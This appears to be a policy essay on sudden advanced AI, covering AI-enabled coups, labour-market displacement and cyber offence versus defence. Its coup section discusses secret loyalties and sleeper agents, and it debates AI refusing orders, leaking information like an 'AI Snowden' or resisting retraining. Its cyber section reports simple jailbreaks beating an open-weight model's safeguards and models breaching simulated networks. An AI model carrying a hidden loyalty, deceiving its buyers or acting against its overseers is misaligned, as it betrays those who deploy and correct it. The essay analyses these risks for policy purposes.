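The simplest route to a coup is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one person. A president could insist that military robots obey the president above everyone else, and use loyal systems in the civil service to watch opponents. The plotters might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Afterwards, a general strike would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work.

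Loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into its successors. By the time the army bought its drones, the only human who knew might be the person the drones really obeyed. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get the chance to act on it, though only as demonstrations.

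Finally, a small group could keep the best AI to itself. The group would then have expert help with weapons, hacking, propaganda and constitutional loopholes, while its opponents had much weaker systems. This is most dangerous if one project is far ahead of the others, so a slower arrival might help here by giving rivals and regulators time to catch up.

Only some of this is compatible with good alignment. A drone with a secret loyalty isn't reasonably well aligned, even though it perfectly obeys whoever it is secretly loyal to, because it deceives the army that bought it. Open loyalty is harder to classify. A reasonably well aligned system should refuse an order to arrest the opposition, because the order isn't legitimate. But a president planning a coup will say the order is legitimate, and may have a lawyer's opinion and an emergency decree to support the claim. Whoever decides what the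 system counts as legitimate therefore has a great deal of power.

### Is it worse than AI taking over?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, it would deserve more work because so few people study it. A reader objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build AI. If a human takeover destroyed 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroyed all of it, the human takeover would lose less value in expectation whenever the chance of an AI takeover was otherwise above 10%.

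One reply in the same discussion was that a coup would make an AI takeover easier. The plotter would have to give AI a lot of power with little human supervision, since most people would oppose the plan. If the AI then handed the power back to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and the risk of AI takeover was lower to begin with. For the same reason, the objection loses nearly all its force if we assume good alignment from the start.

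Another reader worried about how politicians would use the warning. A leader who feared a coup might install allies at the AI companies so that any coup would come from the leader's own side. The response was that such alliances often break down, so nearly everyone would benefit more from supporting rules that stop anybody from seizing power. This is true of nearly everyone, but a leader who expects to win may disagree.

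### Does better alignment increase misuse?

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines a possible trade-off in which aligning AI makes it less likely to take control for itself but more likely to help a person take control. A would-be dictator would need an AI that reliably follows instructions throughout a plan, and alignment might provide that. The paper considers AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, which is more than this question assumes.

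The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the trade-off follows from the definition of alignment, because a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that the trade-off depends on whom the system is aligned with. A system aligned only with a company's board puts everyone else at risk, but if it is aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside the group for it to harm on the group's behalf.

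In practice, though, they think many alignment methods do make misuse easier, because a method that makes a model follow one set of goals will usually work for another. For example, developers train models on ratings of their answers, and anyone who can retrain a model can supply different ratings. The researchers who developed constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, admitted that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Other methods directly change a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and could also make it less honest.

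Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish a system that shares its users' goals today from one that continues to share those goals as they change. The second kind is less likely to turn against its users later, but more useful to them if they become tyrants.

They call their conclusion speculative, and it isn't an argument for leaving AI misaligned, which would just exchange one danger for the other. Some technical work, such as making models harder to manipulate with cleverly written requests, may avoid the trade-off. They are more hopeful about social measures, including independent risk assessments, clear liability for harm and less racing between developers, because these could reduce both risks. Publishing a model's parameters is harder to judge, because it gives criminals access but also makes it harder for a small group to keep powerful AI to itself.

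### Should the AI refuse?

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and developers could train AI to refuse similar orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a section on avoiding dangerous concentrations of power. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak calls that section thoughtful and agrees that a model's character matters. But he thinks relying on the model's character to stop a power grab is "doomed to fail".

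He thinks Edward Snowden, the contractor who revealed American surveillance programmes in 2013, did some good, but that it is undemocratic for a company to build an "AI Snowden". AI would also often lack the facts. A human official can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours, but a model on a classified network has only the information its operators give it, so it may be unable to tell whether a request to plan a convoy is part of an exercise or a coup. Armies also want systems that follow predictable rules, so they will press developers for models that refuse less.

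Others put more trust in the AI's character. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that if good values are a main defence against misuse, developers should never produce a "helpful-only" model, an internal version without refusals. Someone replied that this was plausible, and that companies could train models that were useful internally but still refused some requests. They could make unrestricted copies only for particular safety tests and delete them afterwards.

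But a model with firm values could be a problem if the values were wrong. Another reader worried that such a mistake would be irreversible, and wanted humans to be able to adjust any AI powerful enough to take over. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the same conflict. A very capable system that firmly resisted misuse would mostly succeed, but safety researchers usually want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it. Corrigibility may also let people who want to misuse a system change it.

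The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because refusing an order is different from fighting the person who gave it. A drone can refuse to fire on parliament without leaking anything, arresting anyone or resisting being switched off. This answers Barak's worry about an AI Snowden, though not his point that the drone may not know what it is being used for. The plotter's obvious next step is to retrain the drone. So refusals protect a country only if retraining requires approval from several people, including some whom the plotter can't dismiss.

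## Can labour markets absorb rapid displacement?

Disagreements about whether society could cope are often about what would happen to displaced workers, rather than how much work AI could do. An insurance clerk who is back at work in three months needs some help with the rent, but one who is still out of work after two years has probably spent her savings and may have stopped looking.

### Why speed matters

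Let *s* be the share of employed people who become unemployed each month, *f* the share of unemployed people who find work, and *u* the unemployment rate. Each month *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force becomes unemployed and *fu* finds a job. Unemployment settles where these two flows are equal, which gives

u = s ÷ (s + f)

If *s* is 1% and *f* is 25%, unemployment is 3.8%, roughly the American rate in normal times.

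If AI displaces a further 10% of workers over ten years, it adds 0.08 percentage points to *s*, and unemployment rises to about 4.2%. If it displaces them over one year, it adds 0.83 points, and unemployment rises to about 6.8%. The same number of people lose their jobs in both cases, but in the slow case most of them have found new ones before the next group starts looking.

Fast displacement could also lower *f*, because displaced workers would compete for the same vacancies. If *f* halved to 12.5%, the average search would last eight months instead of four, and unemployment would rise to about 12.8%.

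These are steady-state approximations, meaning the levels unemployment would settle at if the monthly rates stayed the same. With *f* at 25%, unemployment would nearly reach that level within the year. With *f* at 12.5%, it would reach about 11.4% by the end of the year, then start to fall as the extra job losses stopped. The formula also treats all workers as interchangeable and leaves out pay and anyone who has stopped looking for work.

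### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when displaced people have to change occupation. Anthropic, which sells AI systems, published the paper in September through its research institute. The estimate of how much work AI can already do comes from data on the use of Claude. The paper gives the authors' views, not necessarily Anthropic's.

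In the model, the economy is made up of many tasks, such as reviewing a contract, and firms give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. AI can do a task alone or help a person do it faster. It directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of American workers. As AI spreads, output rises and firms need fewer cognitive workers. They need more builders, electricians and care assistants, because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer and AI can't do it.

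Office workers therefore have to move into the growing occupations, which takes time for two reasons. Employers there advertise only some of their extra jobs each month, and outsiders search for them less effectively. In normal times, an hour of an outsider's job-hunting is as effective as about ten minutes by someone already in those occupations, and in the most extreme scenario it is as effective as less than three. Meanwhile, pay for cognitive work falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms cut staff.

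Before AI has any effect, 0.92% of workers in the model leave their jobs each month and 23% of the unemployed find one, which gives the same 3.8% unemployment as the example above. The scenarios then lead to these results at the start of 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of all tasks affected by AI** | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| **GDP, compared with no AI** | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
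| **GDP growth per year** | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Average wage, compared with no AI** | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| **Cognitive wage** | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Wage in other occupations** | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Labour share** | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

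In the modest scenario, AI works alone on half of the tasks it affects and creates one new task for people for every two it automates. In the extreme scenario, it works alone on nine tenths of the tasks it affects and creates no new ones. Good alignment probably moves an economy towards the extreme scenario, since employers can leave a trustworthy system unsupervised.

Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They think the US labour market has coped before with changes on the scale of the first two, but not the third.

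### Why unemployment rises so much

The model's extreme result, 17.9% unemployment, depends much more on slow hiring than on the number of jobs lost. Cognitive employment falls by 21.5% in three and a half years, or about 0.5% a month. If we add these losses to normal turnover and assume that people still find work at the usual rate, the formula gives unemployment of about 5% for cognitive workers. Most of the losses come near the end, but even doubling the monthly rate to account for this gives only about 7%. To reach 17.9%, the share of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job each month has to fall from about 21% to between 5% and 8%.

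Firms in the model shrink first by not replacing people who leave, and lay off staff only if that isn't enough. So some of the unemployed would be people who left a job in the ordinary way and couldn't get another.

How hard it would be for displaced workers to change occupations is largely a guess, because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure it. Korinek and colleagues report that, in ordinary times, unemployed sales and office workers who find a job find it outside the cognitive group 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals. They also asked 10,980 American adults how long a worker displaced by AI in 2030 would need to find a job in a new occupation. The typical answer was about eight months, which happens to match the case above where *f* halves.

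AI could help people look for work, but only to a limited extent. If every applicant's assistant sends 200 perfect applications, employers have more to read but the same number of jobs to fill. AI would help more by teaching a former claims handler to wire a house, though she would still need practice, a licence and an employer willing to hire a beginner.

### Low unemployment can also be bad news

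Unemployment alone is a poor measure of the harm, because wages can fall instead. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, if cognitive wages adjust at once, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030, slightly fewer than today, but cognitive wages are 42% lower than they would have been without AI. If wages adjust very slowly, 24% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those who keep their jobs earn slightly more than they would have without AI.

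Average wages also depend on how fast companies can add data centres and other capital. If they can add much less than the main version assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9% below what it would be without AI, instead of nearly 10% above.

In the main version, all the extra income goes to owners of capital, while workers as a group earn about as much as they would without AI. Restoring cognitive workers' income would take an annual transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. The rest of the economy would still be over 20% better off. But AI could also replace many workers while making the work only slightly cheaper. In one such case, GDP rises by 7.2% and compensating cognitive workers takes 84% of the gain.

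### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out recessions, financial crises, catastrophes and policy changes, as well as the possibility that people who lose their wages spend less and so cause further layoffs. Displaced workers in the model who change occupation earn the same as everyone else in their new occupation from the start. Past studies found that displaced workers took pay cuts of 10% to 20% when they found new jobs, with the largest losses among those who changed occupation. These simplifications mostly make the scenarios look too mild.

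Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model for general readers, lists other objections from outside economists who reviewed a draft. Some saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that AI might speed up technological progress much more than the model allows.

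The main limitation here is that AI affects only about half of today's cognitive work even in the extreme scenario, whereas a sudden arrival would mean automating nearly all of it. Suppose three quarters of cognitive jobs disappeared in three years. About 47% of all workers would then have to move into occupations that now employ 38%, more than doubling employment in those occupations. By the formula, unemployment would be about 8% if unemployed people still found work at the normal rate, but over 30% if only 5% of them found a job each month.

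The model also assumes that robots don't improve quickly. If they did, the electrician's job might not last much longer than the accountant's.

### Would the jobs disappear at all?

When AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that employment does not fall. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet* that Amodei made a version of this argument in May 2026. He said that if AI does 90% of a job, people spend all their time on the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he warned that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

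Employment can survive a tenfold rise in productivity only if customers buy about ten times as much. Suppose tax preparers can handle twice as many returns, and the price halves. If each 1% cut in price leads people to buy about 1% more, demand doubles and every preparer keeps their job. If it leads them to buy only half a percent more, demand rises by 41%, and 29% of the preparers lose their jobs.

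Korinek and colleagues assume the second, weaker response, though published estimates fall on both sides of the dividing line. Some of their reviewers doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all. The answer surely varies by service. Most people need one tax return a year at any price, but they might want much more legal advice or tutoring if it were cheap.

Demand protects jobs only if people still do part of the work. If AI did all the tutoring, for example, customers could buy a hundred times as much of it without anyone hiring a human tutor.

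### Telephone operators and Chinese imports

In the early twentieth century, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that automated at different times and finds that when a city automated, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

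Later groups of young women were as likely to have a job as earlier ones, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more staff. But ten years later, the women who were already operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working altogether. So the labour market adjusted mostly because new people started in different jobs.

The growth of imports from China caused more lasting damage. The economist David Autor and various co-authors estimated that it eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million American jobs from 1999 to 2011. They also found that between 1992 and 2007, workers who started out in heavily exposed manufacturing industries earned about half a year's pay less in total than similar workers in lightly exposed ones. Areas that competed with Chinese factories had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people on disability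 and other benefits.

Under the formula, even 2.4 million job losses spread over twelve years would raise national unemployment by less than a twentieth of a percentage point. But the national rate is a poor guide to conditions in a town whose furniture factory has closed, where *f* for a 50-year-old cabinetmaker might be close to zero. The trade also lowered prices and created new service jobs, as Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* points out, but most of those benefits went to people who lived elsewhere.

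The location of the new jobs probably explains much of the difference. A city that no longer needed operators usually had growing offices nearby, while many factory towns had no other large employer. Office workers today are spread across the country, so in this respect AI looks more like the mechanical switch. But the switch replaced only one occupation, which accounted for around 2% of young women's jobs, and did not affect typing or bookkeeping. AI would affect most kinds of office work at once, including the kinds that employed young women who would earlier have become operators.

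### What the data show so far

So far there is little sign of mass displacement in the United States. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, wrote in July 2026 that the company's research showed no significant effect of AI on the labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were roughly as many vacancies as unemployed people. He found that unemployment hadn't risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates than among other workers, and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

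Lichtenberg notes that this is awkward for McCrory's boss, Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That forecast could still come true, since its deadline is some way off. But even the extreme scenario, with 11.9% unemployment in 2030, is only just within his range.

The evidence of harm is strongest for young people. In an August 2026 update to their "canaries in the coal mine" research, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title nevertheless begins "No Widespread Displacement". McCrory agrees that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has weakened over the past year.

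These findings conflict less than they seem to. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never got a first job as an analyst doesn't count as an unemployed analyst. If companies are using AI to avoid hiring rather than to dismiss people, McCrory's comparison would miss much of the effect. Such a hiring slowdown would also match the early stage of the model, in which firms shrink by leaving posts empty.

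That doesn't prove AI is the cause, though. Companies that want to save money for any reason find it easier to cancel a graduate scheme than to dismiss experienced staff. Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* finds no conclusive research yet on how AI affects entry-level employment.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that the labour share fell to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026. It was already shrinking before then, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The 53% figure also isn't directly comparable with the conventional 60% that Korinek and colleagues start from.

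We also can't tell from today's data which scenario we are in. All three start from the same figures for mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027. We would therefore expect low unemployment in 2026 even if the extreme scenario were going to happen.

### If a recession came first

Jason Furman, who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, worries that a recession would make layoffs permanent. When a company cuts staff in an ordinary downturn, it usually has to hire again once customers come back. If the remaining staff have learned to cover the work with AI by then, the company may never fill those posts.

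A recession could make displacement much more sudden than the technology alone would. Managers often put off dismissing people they no longer strictly need, because dismissals are unpleasant and bad for morale. A recession gives them a reason to make several years' worth of dismissals in one quarter, just as other companies have stopped hiring. In the formula, *s* rises and *f* falls at the same time. The displaced workers then spend less, so other people lose their jobs too, including waiters and builders whose work AI can't do.

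The American recession of 2020 was unusual because so many of the people laid off were waiting to be called back. Unemployment soared and then fell quickly as restaurants and shops reopened. If the same share of people lost their jobs in an AI-era recession but had no old employer to return to, the recovery would probably take years. This mechanism is plausible but has not been observed, since no country has had a serious recession with today's AI.

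### Could income support arrive in time?

In the United States, people who lose their job through no fault of their own can claim unemployment insurance, which states run and employers fund through payroll taxes. The system generally excludes the self-employed, who numbered about 16.5 million in 2025. It also excludes most people without about a year of recent earnings. New graduates who can't find a first job therefore get nothing, although the evidence of harm from AI is strongest for them. *AI Is Changing Work*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, puts the share of unemployed Americans who receive benefits at only about one in four.

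Many people can't wait long for help. Equitable Growth cites a 2025 Federal Reserve survey in which 37% of respondents said they couldn't cover a $400 expense with cash or its equivalent.

Unemployment benefits are also temporary, usually lasting up to 26 weeks, or about six months. If 25% of unemployed people find work each month, about 18% of those who lose their jobs are still looking when the payments stop. If that rate halved to 12.5%, about 45% would still be looking.

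CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* describes a bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would extend benefits for 52 weeks if unemployment reached 8.5%. In the example where *f* halves, unemployment would pass that level after about five months, just before the first displaced workers ran out of money. But if a tenth of workers lost their jobs in a year and *f* stayed the same, unemployment would peak below 7%. The extension wouldn't start in that case or in the substantial scenario. A rule based on how long people have been out of work would cover these cases better than one based on the national unemployment rate.

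The pandemic showed that Congress can move much faster than this. In 2020 it opened unemployment benefits to gig workers and the self-employed, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88% nationally. The share varied widely between states, and was 90% in California but only 25% in Florida. However, the virus was clearly the cause of the job losses, and people didn't blame the workers. The cause of a slow decline in graduate hiring would be much easier to dispute.

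#### Proving that AI did it

In the United States, the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme supported people who had lost their jobs to foreign competition. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) applies that experience to AI. It argues that future help should match the scale of the disruption, give workers a say in what they do next, and arrive quickly, without complicated approvals.

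Claims would be hard to approve quickly if claimants had to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. A factory worker could point to the imports that replaced her product, but an office worker may know only that her department shrank after a reorganisation, and her employer may not be sure how much AI contributed. A bill by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make large companies report AI-related layoffs, which would help researchers. But companies would still have to decide which layoffs to count, and graduates who were never hired wouldn't appear in the reports. It would be simpler to help everyone who has lost work, whatever the cause.

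#### Insuring wages

Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds a job, even if it pays much less than the old one. Wage insurance makes up part of the difference. For example, someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $40,000 might receive half of the loss, or $10,000 a year, for two years. Marketplace's *The case for wage insurance to offset future job disruption* (2024) describes a version within the trade programme, for workers aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in their new job. Three economists found that it substantially raised these workers' chance of finding work and their total earnings, apparently by encouraging them to take a new job quickly.

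Several people now want something similar for AI. Litan proposes insuring workers against the disruption AI causes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. A plan he co-wrote two decades ago, Brookings' *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, gives some idea of what such insurance might cost. It would have paid displaced full-time workers half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year for two years, at an estimated cost of $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker.

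These figures are based on ordinary rates of displacement. They imply about 140 million insured workers. If a tenth of them lost their jobs in one year, found worse ones and received the maximum, the cost would be $140 billion a year, which is forty times the original estimate but still less than half a percent of American GDP. The cap would have to be higher today because wages have risen a lot since then, but even so, cost isn't the main obstacle.

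The bigger problem is that wage insurance pays only people who have found a new job. It would work well if lower-paid jobs were plentiful, but would do little if *f* collapsed. *Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, therefore proposes two tiers. The first would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, for widespread and persistent joblessness, would shift the emphasis to a guaranteed income, with less pressure to look for work.

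Solon, a Hudson Institute fellow, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, object to the whole approach, arguing that past programmes did little for the people changing jobs and raised costs for everyone else, and that new ones could leave millions idle. They have a point about retraining, which can't help much if nobody knows which jobs will still exist when the course ends. Their worry about idleness is also reasonable while jobs are available. But Marinescu argues that it matters less if AI makes work scarce throughout the economy, because denying people support doesn't create jobs for them.

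### Countries with few AI companies to tax

The American proposals mostly assume that the government can tax whoever profits. According to CBS News, a bill by Senator Mark Kelly would introduce a 50% tax on the AI industry's excess profits, a tax on AI usage and a 5% tax on digital advertising. A House bill would tax AI companies by the token, at a rate that rises with unemployment. Such taxes are attractive partly because they would raise the most money when displaced workers needed it most, though a tax on usage might also slow automation.

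The Philippines couldn't copy this easily, because the profits from replacing a Manila call centre would be in the United States. The Philippine government could charge sales tax on AI sold to local firms, as many countries already do on imported digital services. But it couldn't tax a system that an Ohio company used in Ohio, even if that system had replaced Filipino workers. Its income-tax receipts would fall in the same month that those workers applied for help.

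Growth would also do less to help workers outside the United States. In the extreme scenario, the United States can afford to compensate its workers because capital income is 81% higher than it would have been without AI. Other countries would get cheaper software and services, but little of that income unless their citizens or pension funds owned shares in the companies that earned it. A government could start buying such shares now, while it still has the tax receipts to pay for them. But a poor country with urgent bills for schools and hospitals can't put much aside, and the shares might be a bad investment. Without that investment, it would depend on rich countries choosing to share the revenue.

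## Would cheap AI help attackers before defenders?

For society to cope, AI would have to help defenders early, not just help them more than attackers in the long run. A software repair or a vaccine that arrives three months after an attack can't undo the harm already done, whereas a government can still make up most of what a displaced worker lost if her income support arrives three months late.

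### The offence–defence balance

Cheap AI lowers the cost of both attacking and defending, so we can't tell from its skill at hacking or biology whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

Lower costs change which targets are worth attacking. Suppose an extortionist expects $50,000 from a successful attack on a small clinic, and each attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour. The attacks are profitable only if more than one in five succeeds. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $200, they are profitable if more than one in 250 succeeds. To remain as unattractive a target, the clinic would have to reduce the share of attacks that succeed to a fiftieth of its previous level.

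Defenders benefit too, because a supplier that finds a flaw in its software can send the same repair to every customer. Each repair leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find. But the repairs have to be thorough, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that AI can find, the supplier repairs 90, and an attacker later finds ten of the original 100 at random. The chance that at least one of those ten is still open is about 67%. If the supplier repairs 99, the chance falls to 10%.

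Similar AI systems would tend to find the same flaws in a program, which helps a defender who looks first. But every new version of the program may add more flaws.

### When an aligned system helps the wrong person

A hospital's security engineer and a criminal can both ask an AI to look for weaknesses in the hospital's network. The AI cannot reliably tell them apart, so it will sometimes help the criminal even if it refuses to help anyone it identifies as one. Developers reduce this problem by checking customers' identities, monitoring how they use the model and closing suspicious accounts.

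The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose options for controlling an open-weight model once they release it. If a user then trains the model to stop refusing harmful requests, the altered copy may be very well aligned with that user's goals, even if those goals are harmful.

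Some open-weight models are released with weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, though they also say GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

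A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient data to anyone, and no supplier can withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Zhipu model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

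### How much time defenders have

The most capable AI models have usually been closed, with the developer controlling access. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

She doesn't think restrictions can preserve the buffer indefinitely. Although the best models cost more and more to build, matching any given level of performance gets rapidly cheaper. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium.

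Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones in general capability, on average, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The true gap may be larger, because *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two.

The gap between open and closed models seems to be somewhat longer in cyber security. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The long simulations resemble a real attack more closely, but AISI considers them weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 matches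 the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

These estimates measure how long open-weight models took to reach an older level of ability. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability as quickly.

#### Four months to prepare and nine to repair

Suppose that on 1 January a closed model becomes much better at finding software flaws, and its developer gives hospitals and their suppliers access the same day. On 1 May, an open-weight model can do the same. If finding the flaws, writing patches and installing them takes nine months, the hospitals finish on 1 October. For the five months in between, anybody with suitable hardware can use the open-weight model to look for flaws that the hospitals haven't patched.

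The hospitals would be exposed for only one month if either the lag were eight months or the repairs took five months. But if the hospitals didn't get access to the closed model until March, they would finish in December and be exposed for seven months.

If models made a similar jump every four months, the hospitals might never catch up. Each jump would leave them exposed for five months, so the next period of exposure would start before the last one ended. Even if they could work on several rounds of repairs at once, they would always have some flaws open from May onwards.

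To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay open releases for a limited time and that researchers get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities. If the hospitals in the example had started general repairs in October, three months before the closed model arrived, they would have been exposed for only two months. Hospitals can make some of these repairs without the new model, since they can replace old computers and test backups without knowing exactly which flaws AI will find.

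*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society needs to adapt to AI as well as limit what it can do. Toner adds a deadline for adapting. She admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive within a few years alongside economic and political turmoil, a scenario close to the sudden arrival considered here. A foreign intelligence service might also steal a closed model rather than wait for an open-weight one.

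### Why defence could win in cyber security

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that AI will probably end up helping cyber defenders more than attackers. He thinks software is insecure partly because companies earn more from new features than from repairs, and flaws often hurt customers rather than the company. The typesetting program TeX hasn't faced this pressure. Its creator, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed errors since, and the program is now nearly free of them.

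If AI made programming almost free, a company wouldn't have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. Barak also hopes that AI will eventually make formal verification practical for large programs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of error instead of finding errors one at a time. In the meantime, the AI security staff he wants for hospitals and city halls could install updates and watch for intruders.

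Defenders could also search for flaws more thoroughly than criminals if responsible organisations have most of the computing power and more of it produces more intelligence. But a cloud company's computers won't protect a clinic unless somebody pays to use them for that purpose.

The argument that AI will favor defenders in the long run is convincing for software that someone still maintains, but weaker for, say, a fifteen-year-old hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Barak himself thinks attackers may adopt AI sooner, which could matter more in the short run than defenders' eventual advantage.

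### What the tests found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had completed a simulated attack on a much better protected one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, without human help, although AISI had deliberately left no way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

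The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the typical cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled and faced automated protection but no human defenders. The network was small, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results weren't proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation,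 or that it could evade a capable security team.

But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them. Haigh also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The test therefore better indicates what could happen to a city hall with nobody on duty at night than to a bank with a large security team.

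OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI published its result only on 1 December, so an organisation that first heard of the danger then would have one to five months before such a model appeared.

### Giving defenders the model first

Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its restricted release as a success. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had abilities similar to Mythos Preview's.

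OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, gave selected organisations early access, and made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. It planned to widen access for cyber security work through a programme called Daybreak.

Once 10,000 vulnerabilities have been found, somebody still has to write each repair, check that it doesn't break anything else and get users to install it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 exploited flaws in six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, before the repairs had reached users. A head start therefore helps defenders most if they use it to get repairs installed as well as written.

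The wave of vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", is consistent with this. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks AI's cyber risks began to materialise then. Emergency responders were strained, but he took that as a sign that the system was working, because more people were repairing more software. The number of disclosures can't show whether he is right, because it would rise both if defenders were clearing old flaws and if attackers were creating new emergencies.

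Attackers are already using AI too. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. This doesn't show how much AI contributed or whether the attackers could have managed without it.

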